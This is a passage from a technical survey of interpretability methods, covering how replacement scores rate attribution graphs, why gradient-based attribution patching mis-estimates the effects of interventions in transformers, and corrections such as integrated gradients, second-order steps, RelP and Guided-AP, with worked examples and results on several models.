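Lindsey and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and a small Llama model. CLTs generally scored higher than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters. Dictionaries with lower reconstruction error usually had higher replacement scores, but in GPT-2, adding a skip connection (a linear path from a transcoder's input straight to its output) reduced reconstruction error without improving the replacement score. This is probably because the skip connection carries forward errors from earlier layers along with the features. Carrying both forward lowers reconstruction loss, but only the features count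 toward the replacement score.

Matching the model's output more closely didn't help either. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned one set of GPT-2 transcoders on a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence, with all the transcoders inserted at once. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. They tried only one weighting of the two losses, so another weighting might do better.

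The two kinds of measure can also rank methods differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs from neurons for 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units per token. These graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs built from the Gemma Scope transcoders, even though pruned neurons with a small trained correction match the model's output better than transcoders do. Transcoders that keep a fixed number of features per token did not have higher replacement scores than neurons. A graph of all the neurons scores 1.0 but is too large to read.

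The scores also vary with prompt length. Der and colleagues scored graphs for 300 conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at four of its layers. Both scores rose as conversations grew from two to six turns. The reason is unknown, so it isn't safe to compare scores from prompts of very different lengths. Over the same range, the edge weights became worse at predicting the effects of interventions, so better scores don't guarantee more accurate edges.

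### What the scores leave out

Error terms record only reconstruction error. If a graph's edges come from gradients through the original MLPs, as they must when SAEs cover only some layers, linearization error doesn't lower either score. The scores also don't drop when the graph omits information about why attention heads attend where they do.

Taking absolute values also hides cancellation. Suppose a feature receives 5 and −5 from two other features and 1 from an error term. The error term's share is only 9%, but the other inputs cancel, so the whole net input comes from the error. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead. In the five-node example, this would raise the replacement score from 0.65 to 0.80 without any change in the transcoders, so scores are comparable only if researchers calculate them the same way.

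An error term that makes up a small share of a feature's input can still determine whether the feature is active, because features have thresholds. In the earlier example of a feature with a threshold of 1.0, the error term accounts for only 19% of the input in absolute terms, yet the feature would be inactive without it.

An explanation can get a perfect score without describing the mechanism the model uses. The CLT that bypassed a neuron in the hand-built XOR network would score 1.0 on both measures because its reconstruction was exact.

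In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) studied a CLT graph of Gemma 2 2B for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their program sorted 458 of the graph's features into eight groups by how they responded to related prompts. The resulting explanation had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A hand-built explanation with only 21 features scored 0.70 and 0.30, respectively.

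They then tried to change the model's answer to Austin on prompts about the other 49 states by suppressing the features for the original state and amplifying those for Texas. This worked in 40 of the 49 cases with the program's groups for Texas and in 38 with the hand-built groups, although the program chose which features to suppress in both versions. The large difference in replacement score had almost no effect on the results of this test.

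Choosing features by influence alone worked much worse. With about 100 of the most influential features, Birardi and Paulo changed the answer in only 6 of the 49 cases, even though these features had more total influence than the program's groups. Many of these features probably represent what all the prompts share, such as a request for a capital city. Such features help the model produce an answer, but they don't determine which city it names.

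## Estimating effects with a gradient, and when the estimate fails

The replacement and completeness scores don't measure linearization error, the difference between an intervention's true effect and its gradient estimate. This error can occur whenever a researcher uses a gradient to estimate an effect instead of running the intervention.

### The estimate and its cost

Let $M$ be the output measure as a function of one activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that a patch makes to it. Taylor's theorem expands the patched output around the unpatched one:

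$$M(a+\delta) = M(a) + \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the activation moves. The remainder $\Phi$ collects everything of third order and above. The true effect of the patch is $\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a)$. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term,

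$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

so its error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi(\delta)$.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* justifies dropping the higher-order terms by the way researchers choose their prompts. If two prompts differ in only one detail, patching one activation from one run into the other should be a small change, and the model should be roughly linear over a small change.

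Attribution patching takes far less compute than patching each component separately. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the three passes of attribution patching are equivalent to about four forward passes, roughly a 30,000-fold reduction. The gap is wider for single neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

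First-order estimates are also additive within a layer. The estimates for all the heads sum to the estimate for the whole attention block, even though the heads' true effects may not sum to the block's true effect. Estimates from different layers can't be added this way, because the estimate for an early head already includes its influence on later heads.

### How curvature builds up with depth

Consider a network whose residual stream is a single number and whose layers each compute $g(x) = x + 0.1x^2$. The unpatched value is 0, and a patch changes it to 1. Each layer has a slope of 1 at 0, so the product of the slopes is 1 and the gradient estimate of the output is 1, however many layers there are.

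| Layers | Gradient's prediction | With the second-order term | True value | Gradient's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 9% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 18% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.37 | 27% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 36% |

Each layer is nearly linear, but the second derivative of the whole stack at 0 is 0.2 times the number of layers. After four layers, the second-order term accounts for 0.40 of the 0.56 error. The remaining 0.16 arises because each layer squares a value that earlier layers have already enlarged.

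Patch size matters as much as depth. A patch of 0.1 becomes 0.104 after four layers, so the gradient's estimate of 0.1 is only 4% too small. The sign of the patch also matters. A patch of −1 becomes −0.70, so the gradient's estimate of −1 is too large in magnitude.

A gradient estimate can miss almost all of an effect when a layer saturates, meaning that its output levels off at both ends. Suppose the four layers feed a final one that computes $1/(1+e^{-10(x-1)})$, which is close to 0 for inputs well below 1 and close to 1 for inputs well above it. At an input of 0 the slope is about 0.00045, so the gradient estimate of the patch's effect is close to 0. But the patch raises the final layer's input to 1.56, and the output rises from almost 0 to 0.996. The estimate is too small by a factor of about 2,200.

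Saturation can also make the gradient overestimate an effect. If the final layer starts at an input of 1, where it is steepest, the gradient predicts that adding 1 will raise the output by 2.5, but the output rises by only 0.5. Nanda considers such overestimates tolerable because a researcher who then patches the top-ranked components will discover them. That researcher won't patch a component that the gradient wrongly ranks near zero, and so will miss the error.

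### Failures in transformers

**Saturated attention.** An attention head turns its scores into weights with a softmax, which makes the weights positive and their sum 1. If only one token's score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve much like the one for the final layer above. If a token has a weight of 0.001 and a patch raises its score by 10, the gradient estimate of its new weight is 0.011, but the actual new weight is 0.96. Kramár and colleagues found this failure in Pythia-12B while patching between a prompt about Barcelona and one about Beijing. Many of the important components that attribution patching ranked too low were queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its scores, and patching them changed the attention weights substantially.

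**Cancellation.** A component can affect the output both directly and through later components, and the two effects may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. A gradient estimate of −0.99 for the indirect effect is off by only 10%, but it makes the estimated total 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Self-repair produces opposing effects like these because later components counteract the change in the earlier one. Of the three worst neuron underestimates that Kramár and colleagues highlight, two involved neurons whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. This error tends to depend on the particular prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces it.

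Compensation can also make the gradient overestimate an effect. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when another head stops working, so patching that head may barely change the output. The backup heads respond nonlinearly, and their response cancels the damage from the full patch but not from every partial patch. Nanda observes that the gradient will therefore tend to mark the redundant head as important, though possibly with the wrong sign. This error is useful to a researcher looking for every part of a mechanism.

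LayerNorm's Jacobian removes almost all of any change along the residual stream's own direction. Suppose a patch rotates the stream by 60° without changing its length. The component along the old direction falls from 1 to 0.5 of the stream's length, and a new perpendicular component of 0.87 appears. The gradient estimate gets the new component right but misses the fall in the old one. For a 10° rotation this fall is only 1.5%, so the error mainly affects large patches.

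Nanda expected gradient estimates to be almost exact for patches to the residual stream near the last layer, since little computation remains there. When they were not, he attributed the error to LayerNorm. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tests that explanation on a version of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), where the model must name the person who receives something, as in the earlier sentence about Mary and John. Across 480 prompts, estimates for the residual stream were no more accurate than in an otherwise similar model that kept LayerNorm. The other nonlinearities are therefore enough to make the estimate inaccurate, at least in this small model.

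Nanda also suggested treating the normalization factor as a constant, which recovers the missing loss but introduces an error whenever the patch changes the residual stream's norm. In the original GPT-2 small, the direct effect of removing a head on the output differed from the value calculated with a constant factor by 49% of the typical effect, averaged over heads.

A gradient estimate can fail when the patch is large. Patching the whole residual stream at one position changes everything the model represents there, and the estimate leaves out interactions between those changes. Suppose a later head responds to the product of two features, $q$ and $k$, and the patch changes both from 0 to 1. The response rises from 0 to 1, but the estimate is 0 because the gradient with respect to each feature is 0 when the other feature is 0. In Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 small, estimates were poor for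 the residual stream and the first MLP's output, but good for other layers' outputs and for individual heads. Later layers seem to use the first MLP's output as a kind of extended token vector. Since a token is one of about 50,000 discrete choices, there is little reason to expect the model to behave linearly between one token's vector and another's.

### Local curvature and network curvature

These failures involve different nonlinearities. Zhang and Wang compared two possible main sources of the error for neurons patched before their activation function. One is the local curvature $f''(z)$, the second derivative of the neuron's activation function at its input $z$. The other is the network curvature, the second derivative of the final output with respect to $z$. Across three models, the network curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between the two was only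 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature left errors above 750%, worse than with no correction. Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch.

Any curvature in the effect of changing an attention head's output or the residual stream must come from later blocks and normalization, because the head's output enters the stream through a linear map.

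The case for neurons is weaker. If $h=f(z)$ is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{dM}{dh}\,f''(z) + \frac{d^2M}{dh^2}\,f'(z)^2$$

The first term is the neuron's own curvature multiplied by its influence on the output, and the second is the curvature of everything after it. Zhang and Wang write the local estimate as $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$, which omits the factor $dM/dh$. Two neurons with the same $f''(z)$ but different influence would have different network curvature even if the rest of the network were linear. A low correlation and a bad correction are therefore unsurprising, and they are weak evidence about where the curvature arises.

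Patching a neuron's input and patching its output are the same intervention, as Kramár and colleagues point out, because the input determines the output. Only the gradient estimates differ. In Pythia-2.8B, Kramár and colleagues measured a median error of 35.4% for inputs and 6.2% for outputs. The network after the neuron is the same in both cases, so the neuron's activation function must cause most of the typical error at its input. A researcher can avoid this part of the error without extra computation by taking the gradient at the output.

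Zhang and Wang also looked at how curvature varies with depth. If $L_3$ is the fastest rate at which the Hessian changes along the patch, the remainder satisfies

$$|\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6}$$

In GPT-2 small, the median estimate of $L_3$ for attention heads fell steadily from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. This fits the quadratic example, since a patch in an early layer has more nonlinear layers after it. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend, with medians between 0.0001 and 0.0009 throughout the network. Each estimate used only three points along the patch, which can miss sharp changes, and the resulting limit failed in 18% of cases in GPT-2 and 5% in Gemma. The GPT-2 failures were concentrated in the first layer.

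### A score for unreliable estimates

The second-order term can serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as its size relative to the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

A high score means that the estimate is unreliable, despite the name. At a score of 0.1, the leading omitted term is a tenth as large as the estimate, and at 1 it is as large as the estimate and could cancel it. Computing $H\delta$ takes one more backward pass and doesn't require building the whole Hessian. $H\delta$ can also be used to correct the estimate.

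In the quadratic example, the score rises from 0.1 for one layer to 0.4 for four, while the true error rises from 0.10 to 0.56 times the estimate. With the saturating layer added, the score is 5.4, which is a clear warning, but the true error is about 2,200 times the estimate. The score depends only on the slope and curvature at the starting point, so it can't measure what happens further along the patch.

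The problem is worse for features with a hard threshold, because below the threshold the slope and curvature are both exactly zero and the score is undefined. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite whenever the estimate is zero, which would flag every inactive feature, including those that the patch leaves inactive.

A test on Pythia-410M measured how well the score detects errors larger than 50%, using 3,600 estimates for attention heads and neurons. The score was higher for an estimate with such an error than for one without it 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with errors this large, but it flagged 40% of all estimates, and only 36% of those flagged had such errors.

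These rates imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, compared with about 3% of those below the threshold. So a low score is fairly good evidence that an estimate is sound, while a high score is mainly a reason to run the real patch. The numbers depend on which components a researcher tests. In another experiment on the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components.

The score worked much better without the very small cases. The components were divided into quarters by patch size, and again by true effect. In the upper three quarters of both divisions, the score ranked a bad estimate above a good one more than 97% of the time in every model. The weaker overall result probably comes from tiny effects, for which the score divides by a number close to zero.

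High scores cluster in particular layers. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the influential heads with the highest scores on the IOI task were in layers 11 to 15. Those layers contain the heads that contribute most to this task, and the estimates had their largest errors there, so the size of the error depends on more than distance from the output. Heads in the middle of a mechanism receive large patches and feed other heads that respond nonlinearly.

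In GPT-2 small, for example, head 11 in layer 4 detects that a name has occurred twice, and the model uses this to choose the other name. Actual patching gave the head an effect of 0.765, the 7th largest of the model's 144 heads. The gradient estimate was only 0.174, which ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have missed this step. The head's score of 1.32 correctly flagged it, but the true error was 3.4 times the gradient estimate.

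### When gradient estimates agree with patching

Researchers often defend gradient estimates by saying that they usually agree with ablation or patching. Whether this is true depends heavily on the component. Zhang and Wang report these median errors, relative to the true effect:

| What the patch replaces | Models tested | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Output of one attention head | Pythia-410M, GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B | 4% to 7% |
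| Output of one neuron | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 4% to 6% |
| Input of one neuron | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, GPT-2 small | 33% to 35% |
| Output of a whole MLP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% |
| Whole residual stream at one layer | Pythia-410M, GPT-2 small | 42% to 45% |

The defence holds for a typical head or neuron output, but not for whole layers. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division in eight models on the IOI task. Attribution patching did worst on MLP outputs and the residual stream. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and true effects of MLP outputs was 0.006. The first MLP, which Nanda had already found to be a problem in GPT-2 small, may explain much of this result, because a few very large effects can dominate a correlation.

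Most heads, however, have little effect on a given prompt, and the heads that matter most in a trace are the exceptions that make up the circuit. For the five heads with the largest true effects, Zhang and Wang found an average error of 15% to 22% of the full range of effects on the IOI task, and 42% to 69% when the model had to complete a factual statement. The five heads with the largest gradient estimates included 78% to 88% of the true top five on IOI, but only 31% to 47% on factual statements. IOI is the standard test case for these methods, and it makes them look more accurate than they are.

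The estimate's error also depends on the size of the patch. For attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7% when the two prompts differed in one random token, 16% when the replacement activation came from a different prompt, and 18% when the experimenters set the activation to zero (zero ablation). Researchers commonly check gradient estimates with zero ablation, but it is often a larger change than the one they want to study.

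Patching a single dictionary feature is usually a small change, even when the dictionary describes the residual stream. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 SAE features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small and found a correlation above 0.999 between estimated and true effects at both layers. By contrast, estimates for patches to the whole stream in the same model had a median error of 42%. The feature result is encouraging for feature-level traces, but it comes from one small model on the IOI task. A high correlation could also hide large relative errors in the many features with small effects.

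Kramár and colleagues provide the best evidence for using attribution patching as a first screen. In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, patching components in the order of their gradient estimates found the most important ones with far fewer runs than any method they tried that was unrelated to attribution patching. It did only slightly worse when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. However, they tested heads and neuron outputs, where the estimates are most accurate, and they scored how well the estimates ranked components, not how well they predicted the size of the effects. Their results therefore support using gradients to decide what to patch, but not treating the estimates as measurements.

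Nanda also defends attribution patching by arguing that it mostly fails where activation patching fails too. For example, if an output changes only when two components change together, neither method will detect this, because each tests one component at a time. But activation patching gives the right answer for a saturated attention head and for the head that detects repeated names, while the gradient doesn't.

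Averaging over more prompts won't necessarily remove the errors in gradient estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a test on GPT-2. Their errors were similar across prompts and consistently biased away from zero, so they largely remain after averaging, whereas random errors would shrink.

Accurate estimates in one kind of model are weak evidence that estimates will be accurate in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one of them, π0.5, estimated and true effects had no significant correlation (0.089). For changes to directions in the instructions, the estimated effect was the largest positive one of any type of change, but the true effect, measured by patching,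 was negative. For other changes, the estimates were reasonably accurate in early layers and increasingly too small in later ones. This reverses the pattern in the quadratic example, where the error grows with the number of layers remaining.

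## Correcting gradient estimates

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect from the slope at the start of the patch, so it misses any change in slope along the way. Researchers can improve the estimate by sampling the slope at more points, adding a term for curvature, changing how the backward pass handles nonlinearities, or learning typical errors from a few exact patches. Most of these corrections take extra compute, sometimes more than the exact patch would.

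### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole patch. Suppose one component's activation moves in a straight line from $a$ to $a+\delta$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\int_0^1 \nabla M(a+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt$$

The average slope along the path gives the exact effect as long as the output measure has no jumps there. A JumpReLU feature jumps at its threshold, and averaging slopes misses that jump. In practice, researchers average the slope at $S$ points, and the estimate approaches the true effect as $S$ grows.

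In the earlier example with four quadratic layers, the starting slope gives an estimate of 1, but the true effect is 1.56. Averaging the slopes a quarter and three quarters of the way along the patch gives 1.54. A path that saturates needs more points. With the saturating final layer added, the true effect is 0.996, but the same two points give 2.26 because one of them falls on the steep part of the curve. Ten evenly spaced points give 0.998.

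Integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass for each point, and each component needs its own path. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten points per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task and call integrated gradients infeasible at this scale. Exact patching, which integrated gradients approximates, is better for one component at a time because it takes only one forward pass. Ten-point integrated gradients takes about 30 times as much compute, assuming a backward pass takes as much as two forward passes.

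Integrated gradients is more useful when a researcher moves many components along one path and scores them all together. The scores then add up to the total effect, but each score may not match the effect of changing that component alone. For example, the earlier head responds to the product of two features, $q$ and $k$. When both move from 0 to 1, the slope with respect to $q$ is the current value of $k$, which averages ½ over the path, so each feature gets a score of ½. These scores correctly add up to 1, the effect of changing both, but changing either feature while the other stays at 0 has no effect.

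### Interpolating the inputs

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied this idea to edges, the connections from one head or MLP to a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the edge from $u$ to $v$ by multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input. Their method, EAP-IG, averages that gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts' token vectors, $e$ and $e'$:

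$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(e'+\tfrac{k}{m}(e-e')\Big)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the two prompts, and $L$ is the loss. Five blends are enough in practice, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP, regardless of the model's depth.

Marks and colleagues interpolated the internal activations instead. Their version needs separate passes for each layer, so it takes more compute as depth grows. Interpolating the inputs avoids this but loses the guarantee about the total, because later activations generally follow a curve when the token vectors move in a straight line. Multiplying the average gradient by the overall change in an activation then no longer gives the exact integral.

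To test EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues built circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small. They set every edge outside a circuit to its value on the other prompt and measured how much of the model's performance remained, which they call faithfulness. When the model had to name a country from its capital, EAP-IG circuits kept at least 20 percentage points more of the performance than EAP circuits of the same size. On subject-verb agreement, EAP circuits kept none of the performance until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the crucial edge from the token vectors to the first MLP. On the IOI task, faithfulness leveled off at about 60% for both methods but passed 80% for circuits built from exact patches.

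EAP-IG's advantage over EAP came from ranking the few most important edges better, as its scores for individual edges were hardly more accurate. Averaging only two gradients, one from each prompt, did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement, so the gradients at points between the two prompts add little in most of these tests.

Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the output measure. Plain attribution patching would give every component a score of zero under this measure, because the divergence from the original model and its gradient are both zero on the unpatched prompt.

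### Second-order corrections

Another option is to keep the starting point and add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{HVP}}=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

The correction, like the reliability score, needs only the Hessian-vector product (HVP) $H\delta$, not the whole Hessian. A first backward pass gives the gradient, and a second one differentiates the number $\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$ to give $H\delta$. Zhang and Wang found that this took about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

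After four quadratic layers, the second-order estimate is 1.40, still short of the true 1.56. To reduce the remaining error, a researcher can split the patch into $K$ equal steps and correct each one where it starts:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{K}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla M(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K}+\frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right],\qquad a_{k-1}=a+\frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta$$

For a smooth output measure, the error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$, where $K$ is the number of steps. In the example, two steps give 1.51, reducing the error from 0.16 to 0.05. With the saturating layer added, one step gives 0.003 instead of 0.996, because the steep part lies further along.

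Zhang and Wang compared these estimates for attention heads. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the full range of effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
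| Gemma-2-2B, factual statements | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual statements | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

In Pythia-410M, a one-step correction more than doubled the error. This can happen when a patch is too large for a parabola to approximate the curve well. For example, $1-e^{-3x}$ rises by 0.95 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The gradient predicts a rise of 3, and adding the second-order term changes the prediction to −1.5, which is less accurate and has the wrong sign. With five steps, the error in Pythia-410M was only slightly lower than with no correction.

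Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, yet its error on factual statements stayed at about 41% in Gemma-2-2B. Five second-order steps, which sample the path differently, gave an error within 0.1 percentage points of that. The two methods also had nearly equal errors on factual statements in Pythia-410M, at about 64%, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at about 32%. On IOI in Pythia-410M, going from 10 points to 35 didn't reduce the error. Since the two methods agree with each other but not with the measured effect, they probably estimate a slightly different patch from the one the experimenters ran. If so, the same mismatch inflates the errors of attribution patching in these cases.

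The correction worked well for typical components. In Pythia-410M, one step reduced the median error from 4.1% to 1.1% for heads and from 45% to 14% for the whole residual stream. It barely helped with neuron outputs, where the median error was only about 4% before the correction.

A researcher can also correct only the components with a high reliability score. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the compute. A stricter threshold saves more compute but can lose most of the benefit. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 7% of components, and correcting them lowered the median error by only a tenth.

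However, an exact patch takes less compute than a separate second-order correction, so it makes more sense to patch the flagged components. Zhang and Wang's answer to the cost problem is to compute one product $H\delta$ for all components together and read off each component's part. For component $i$, this gives

$$\delta_i^{\top}(H\delta)_i=\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\delta_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\delta_j$$

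Only the first term is part of the effect of patching component $i$ alone. The other terms describe interactions between component $i$ and components that a single patch would leave unchanged. In the example with $q$ and $k$, the shared product gives each feature ½, the same wrong answer that integrated gradients gives.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, a later paper by Zhang, Wang and Minxing Zheng, measured these interactions in Qwen3-8B. Their combined size (the square root of the sum of squares) was typically 5.8 times a head's own curvature with 32 heads in the calculation, and 77 times with all 1,152. When there are many components, a shared correction can therefore consist mostly of interactions.

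### Changing the backward pass

A third group of methods, which needs no extra passes, replaces the true slope of some operations with a substitute that works better for large changes. RelP, by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, takes its substitutes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. It multiplies the resulting coefficients by the change in activation, as attribution patching does with the gradient.

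RelP treats the normalization factor as a constant. In models with gated MLPs, which multiply two signals together, it also halves the gradient through the product so that the two signals don't both get full credit. For an activation function such as GELU, which computes $x\,\Phi(x)$, it treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant, so the slope it uses is the output divided by the input. This is the average slope between zero and the current value.

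That average is exact for a patch that sets the neuron's input to zero, but other patches move the input across a different part of the curve. Suppose a patch raises a GELU neuron's input from −2 to 1. The output rises by 0.89, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.26. RelP's rule predicts a rise of 0.07, which has the right sign but is far too small.

Across whole layers, the substitutes work much better than this example suggests. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patches on 100 IOI prompts. The table gives the correlation for attribution patching, followed by the correlation for RelP:

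| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP helps most where attribution patching is weakest, on MLP outputs and the residual stream. For attention outputs, attribution patching was often already accurate, so RelP could improve it only a little. The lowest correlations are for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the near-perfect results for GPT-2 small may not carry over to larger models. RelP also matched ten-point integrated gradients at finding circuits of SAE features in Pythia-70M.

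The relevance rules have no unique justification. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product $2\times3\times4=24$. A rule that splits credit equally at each multiplication assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the inputs 2, 3 and 4 if the network computes $(2\times3)\times4$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $2\times(3\times4)$. Setting any one input to zero lowers the result by 24 in both networks.

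You et al. also tested treating attention patterns as constants in the backward pass. They used BERT, an older language model, on sentiment classification, and compared each word's score with the effect of removing the word. Scores computed with attention held fixed matched the effects of removal better than scores computed by passing relevance through the softmax, especially in the middle and late layers. In early layers, passing relevance through attention could be better.

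Holding attention fixed hides heads that only affect where later heads attend, as it does in attribution graphs. One example is the head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't use this rule in their experiments.

GIM makes a different change to the softmax step. When a patch draws attention away from one token, the softmax gives more to the others, and if they carry similar information, the output barely changes. GIM removes the part of the gradient that reflects this compensation. Zhang and Wang found mixed results. In a comparison on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, but in 12 of 13 tests across models and tasks, it significantly increased the error on the five most important heads. GIM may therefore improve the estimates for ordinary heads while distorting those for the most important ones. It was designed to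 find good circuits, so accuracy on single heads isn't its main purpose.

### Learning from a few exact patches

The errors of attribution patching follow patterns, so a few exact patches can reveal how to correct other estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* proposes Guided-AP, which uses these patterns in two ways.

The first method, Guided-AP, works on a single prompt. In the main tests, it ran 256 exact patches per MLP layer. It spread 64 of them evenly across neurons with small and large estimates, then added the median error to every unchecked estimate. This helps because errors on one prompt often share a sign. It used the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

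The table compares methods on IOI for MLP layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. The error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One second-order step for 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five second-order steps for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
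| Integrated gradients, 8 points, for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 147 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five second-order steps took longer than patching every neuron in the layer exactly. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches. Part of that gap comes from running the patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time.

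Guided-AP lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. But the uncorrected error was already below 2%, and both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction therefore matters more for summing many small effects than for finding the main components.

The sample has to be representative. Shifting by the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates nearly doubled the total error on IOI compared with making no shift.

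The second use is correcting average effects over many prompts. The method measures each head's typical error on a set of calibration prompts and adds it to the head's average estimate on new prompts, without further patching. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual statements in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but increased it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B.

A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Calibration patched the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, so a head's measured errors may not have been typical of it, which is probably why the correction failed. Where the correction did help, it took about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as calibration had used.

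### Accurate components and faithful circuits

More accurate estimates for single components don't always produce a better circuit. A single patch leaves the rest of the model unchanged, whereas a circuit has to work while everything outside it changes at once. Hanna and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on naming the category of an object, such as "gems" for diamonds. An EAP-IG circuit with 2,000 edges reproduced the model's full performance, but circuits built from exact patches did not, even though their edge scores had no approximation error.

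Zhang and Wang found the same split in Gemma-2-2B. On IOI, five second-order steps reduced the error on the most important heads from 16.5% to 6.6%. On the MIB benchmark's measure of how much performance a circuit recovers as it grows, the second-order circuit scored 2.15, better than EAP's 1.28 but well below EAP-IG's 3.29. Plain EAP did best on MIB's other measure, how far the circuit's behavior departs from the full model's. In the other five combinations of model and task they tested, the second-order circuits beat both EAP and EAP-IG on both measures.

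The joint path may help EAP-IG here because the method's scores include interactions. The scores are therefore wrong as estimates of single patches, but they may be useful for choosing edges that work together.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

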